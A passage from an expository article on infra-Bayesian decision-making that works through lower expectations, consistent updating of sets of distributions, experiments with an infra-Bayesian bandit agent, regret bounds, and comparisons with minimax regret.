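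The agent can give probabilities to several such hypotheses. It averages over the hypotheses but takes the worst case within each one. Uncertainty of the second kind, for which the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, is known as *Knightian*. If hypothesis i has probability wᵢ and allows the distributions in Cᵢ, the *lower expectation* of a reward f is

Σ wᵢ · min over P in Cᵢ of E_P[f].

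Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 and allows an average reward of either 6 or 10, while the other has a probability of 0.3 and allows either 0 or 4. The lower expectation is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. An agent that also refused to put probabilities on the hypotheses would calculate a value of 0, the lowest of the four rewards. An agent that gave even odds to the two rewards within each hypothesis and averaged everything would calculate 6.2.

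### Updating a set without abandoning the plan

An agent with a single prior updates by Bayes' rule, but Kovach (2021) notes that this rule has no obvious counterpart for a set of distributions. The simplest idea is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which this undermines the agent's earlier plan. If we add a small bonus to their example, the agent reverses that plan.

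A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in:

- In COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

In both, saying "heads" after heads earns a bonus of 0.1. Before the flip, the two plans worth considering have these average rewards:

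| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The agent plans to say "tails" every time. Then the coin lands heads. Heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent says "heads". It has in effect switched to the first plan and lowered its guarantee from 0.50 to 0.30.

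The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by including the value of the branch that didn't happen. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails", which contributes 0.5 to the average reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts to half the reward still available after heads gives the same four numbers as in the table, so the agent still chooses "tails".

The agent stores each member of its set as a distribution P with a scale λ and an offset b, and values a reward f at λE_P[f] + b. When it observes an event, it keeps only the branches of P in which the event happens, and adds to b λ times the expected reward from the other branches. It then rescales the whole set so that a sure reward of 0 is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. If the set has only one member, this update is the same as Bayes' rule.

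To stay consistent, the agent lets its choice depend on rewards it can no longer get. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) explain that an agent averse to unknown odds generally has to give up one of two principles, either sticking to its earlier plans or deciding only by what can still happen. In their experiment with a three-colour urn, most people who didn't mind unknown odds respected both principles, while most who did mind violated at least one.

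In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) also preserve the plan, but by applying Bayes' rule to only part of the set. In the coin example, dropping every mixture that gives COPY more than an even chance would be enough. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) acknowledge in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* that the update then depends on the available payoffs or on the agent's original plan.

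A rectangular set, as in the standard robust MDP, would remove the conflict. But the best guarantee before the flip would be only 0.30, because the environment after heads could then differ from the one after tails.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in two bandit problems

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, built for small problems in which the state does not change. When given a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

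The first test of Knightian uncertainty is a bandit with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 is at 0.4, it averages 0.3 less per pull than it would with arm 1. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less than it would with arm 2.

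This is a weak test of Bayesian methods, because its Bayesian agents put all their prior probability on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over the range would also lead to arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also never switches away from arm 2. If arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4 for a million steps, it earns 0.3 less than it could on every step. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower arm 1's payoff once the agent switches.

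The second experiment shows more clearly what the agent gives up. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70 percent and the other with a probability of 30 percent, and the agent has to find out which is which. A safe world has no other outcomes, but in a risky world the 70 percent arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The published results imply that this chance is 1 percent and that each run lasts 100 pulls. In a risky world, the 70 percent arm is therefore worth an average of 9.6 less per pull than the other.

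The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which arm pays more, but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that put a probability on the risky world. Some were greedy, always choosing the arm with the higher expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a model at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. Regret is the gap to the oracle policy:

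| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Runs with a disaster | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
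| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6 out of a possible 40, and it earns about 30 per run, compared with about 70 for a Bayesian agent. It never learns that the world is safe because the arm it keeps pulling behaves the same in both kinds of world. The greenhouse agent kept its old watering schedule for the same reason.

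Avoiding the tempting arm lowers reward by 0.4 per pull in a safe world and raises it by 9.6 in a risky one, so it raises average reward if more than 4 percent of worlds are risky. If only 1 percent are risky, it lowers average reward by about 0.3 per pull. A Bayesian agent with a prior probability of 10 percent on a risky world would also have avoided the arm once it had identified it. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a prior that is far too optimistic, but a moderately pessimistic prior would have given much the same protection.

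Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent picked the best policy at each level of predictor accuracy.

### How fast the loss shrinks with learning

An agent with several hypotheses can learn which of them hold. In Kosoy's version of the bandit problem, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and nature may pick a different distribution from it in every round, in response to anything that has happened so far. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The average number of leisure trips from a neighbourhood is constant, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably. The city can learn that average, but it has to plan for the worst split.

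Kosoy's algorithm picks the most optimistic hypothesis still consistent with the data, plays the arm with the best guarantee under it, and discards hypotheses that the results contradict. Over N rounds, its total shortfall grows roughly as √N, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√N. If the constant were 1, the average would be 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. In problems where the best arm's guaranteed reward clearly exceeds the most that any worse arm could yield on average, the total grows only as the logarithm of N, which would put the average near 0.001 after 10,000 rounds.

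*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the √N rate to robust MDPs that restart after each episode. Under the new bound, halving the average shortfall takes four times as many episodes, compared with eight times as many under the best earlier bound. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

These bounds measure the shortfall from the best *guaranteed* reward, not from the oracle's reward. In Aryal and colleagues' first bandit, always pulling arm 2 has no shortfall by this measure, even when arm 1 gives 0.3 more reward. Learning removes the loss from not knowing which set is right, but not the loss from planning for the worst case within that set. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker measure because, in some robust MDPs, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

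The remaining loss depends on how narrow the agent's hypotheses are. Several can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on all of them will earn at least about as much as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. If arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.7, and one hypothesis is that it gives at least 0.7, the agent's average reward will approach 0.7. Aryal and colleagues' agent kept losing 0.3 because it had only a single wide hypothesis.

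With only two arms, an agent doesn't need such hypotheses. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits earn an average reward within about 1/√N of the better fixed arm's, whatever the adversary does. Such an agent would approach 0.7 if arm 1 kept yielding that much, and would still average nearly 0.4 in the worst case. It can therefore avoid the permanent loss of 0.3, though it loses some reward temporarily while it experiments.

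Experimenting is harder to justify when a mistake can lose 1,000 units of reward. The bounds grow in proportion to the range of possible rewards, which is about 1,001 in the trap experiment. With a constant of 1, the bound on the average shortfall would fall below 0.4 only after about six million pulls. The bounds also assume a bandit problem, in which each round starts afresh, so they don't apply to an agent that can do lasting damage.

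Kosoy's √N bound requires each hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly, like the total number of trips. Safety limits are often one-sided, restricting the average outcome only to one side of a boundary. For one family of such hypotheses, Kosoy proved that the average shortfall can shrink no faster than N^(−2/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions, halving the shortfall takes at least about 1,000 times as many rounds.

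### Objections to worst-case choice

A common objection is that the worst-case rule ignores how likely each possibility is. In the four-model example, the designer chose Idle and lost 90 because of a model with a probability of one in 10,000.

Infra-Bayesians can reply that the set should contain probability distributions over the models instead of the models. Suppose the designer accepts the posterior, except that the probability of C might be anything from 1 to 5 percent, with the probability of A adjusted to compensate. The lowest averages are then 68.1 for Fast, 76.5 for Careful, 60.0 for Hedged and 10 for Idle. The designer runs Careful, which has the highest of these, and loses 20 if A is true. Model D hardly matters, because no distribution in the set gives it a probability above 1 in 10,000.

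Somebody had to choose the 5 percent limit, and that choice affects the decision as the choice of a prior would. The designer runs Careful with a limit of 5 percent but would run Fast with a limit below about 3.4 percent. A Bayesian who assigned C a probability of 5 percent would also run Careful.

Sets of probabilities still have an advantage when one belief has to guide many decisions. A pessimist about red in Ellsberg's second urn can use a 40 percent prior on red, but that prior makes a bet on black worth $60. No single prior is cautious about both bets. Similarly, a player facing Omega can't find one distribution that makes every bet look bad.

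A set may also be easier to justify than a prior, because the designer only has to know some property of the world. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how an agent can merge many detailed states of an MDP into a few coarse ones, cover the missing detail with a set of distributions, and still have a guarantee for the original problem. The truth still has to lie within one of the agent's sets, though this is a weaker requirement than matching one of its models exactly. If Aryal and colleagues had left the risky world out of their agent's set, the agent would have walked into the trap like the overconfident Bayesians.

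### Minimax regret

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest gap to the oracle, over all the models in the set, is smallest. In the four-model example, the best payoffs are 100 under A, 80 under B, 60 under C and 10 under D, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 560 | 510 | 560 |
| Careful | 20 | 5 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Hedged | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
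| Idle | 90 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

Minimax regret picks Hedged, which falls 40 short of the best policy if A is true, while the worst-case rule picks Idle, which falls 90 short. Model D has less influence on minimax regret because no policy does well under it, so Hedged trails the best by only 20. However, Hedged has a payoff of −10 under D, so a designer who needs a payoff of at least 0 in every model would have to use Idle.

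Adding a useless policy can also change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose a fifth policy yields 100 under D and −500 under the other three models. Its largest regret is 600, so the designer would never run it. But it raises the best payoff under D to 100, which raises Hedged's largest regret to 110 and leaves Idle's at 90. The designer therefore switches from Hedged to Idle. Adding such a policy doesn't change the choice under the worst-case rule.

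Designers can apply minimax regret to a set of priors instead of a list of models. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* proposes update rules for this case that keep the agent's choices consistent with its earlier plans.

In the trap experiment, minimax regret would hardly reduce the loss. Once the agent knows which arm pays more, its largest possible regret per pull is 0.4 if it avoids that arm and 9.6 if it pulls it. An agent that can randomize would still pull that arm only 4 percent of the time, which lowers the largest regret from 0.4 to 0.384.
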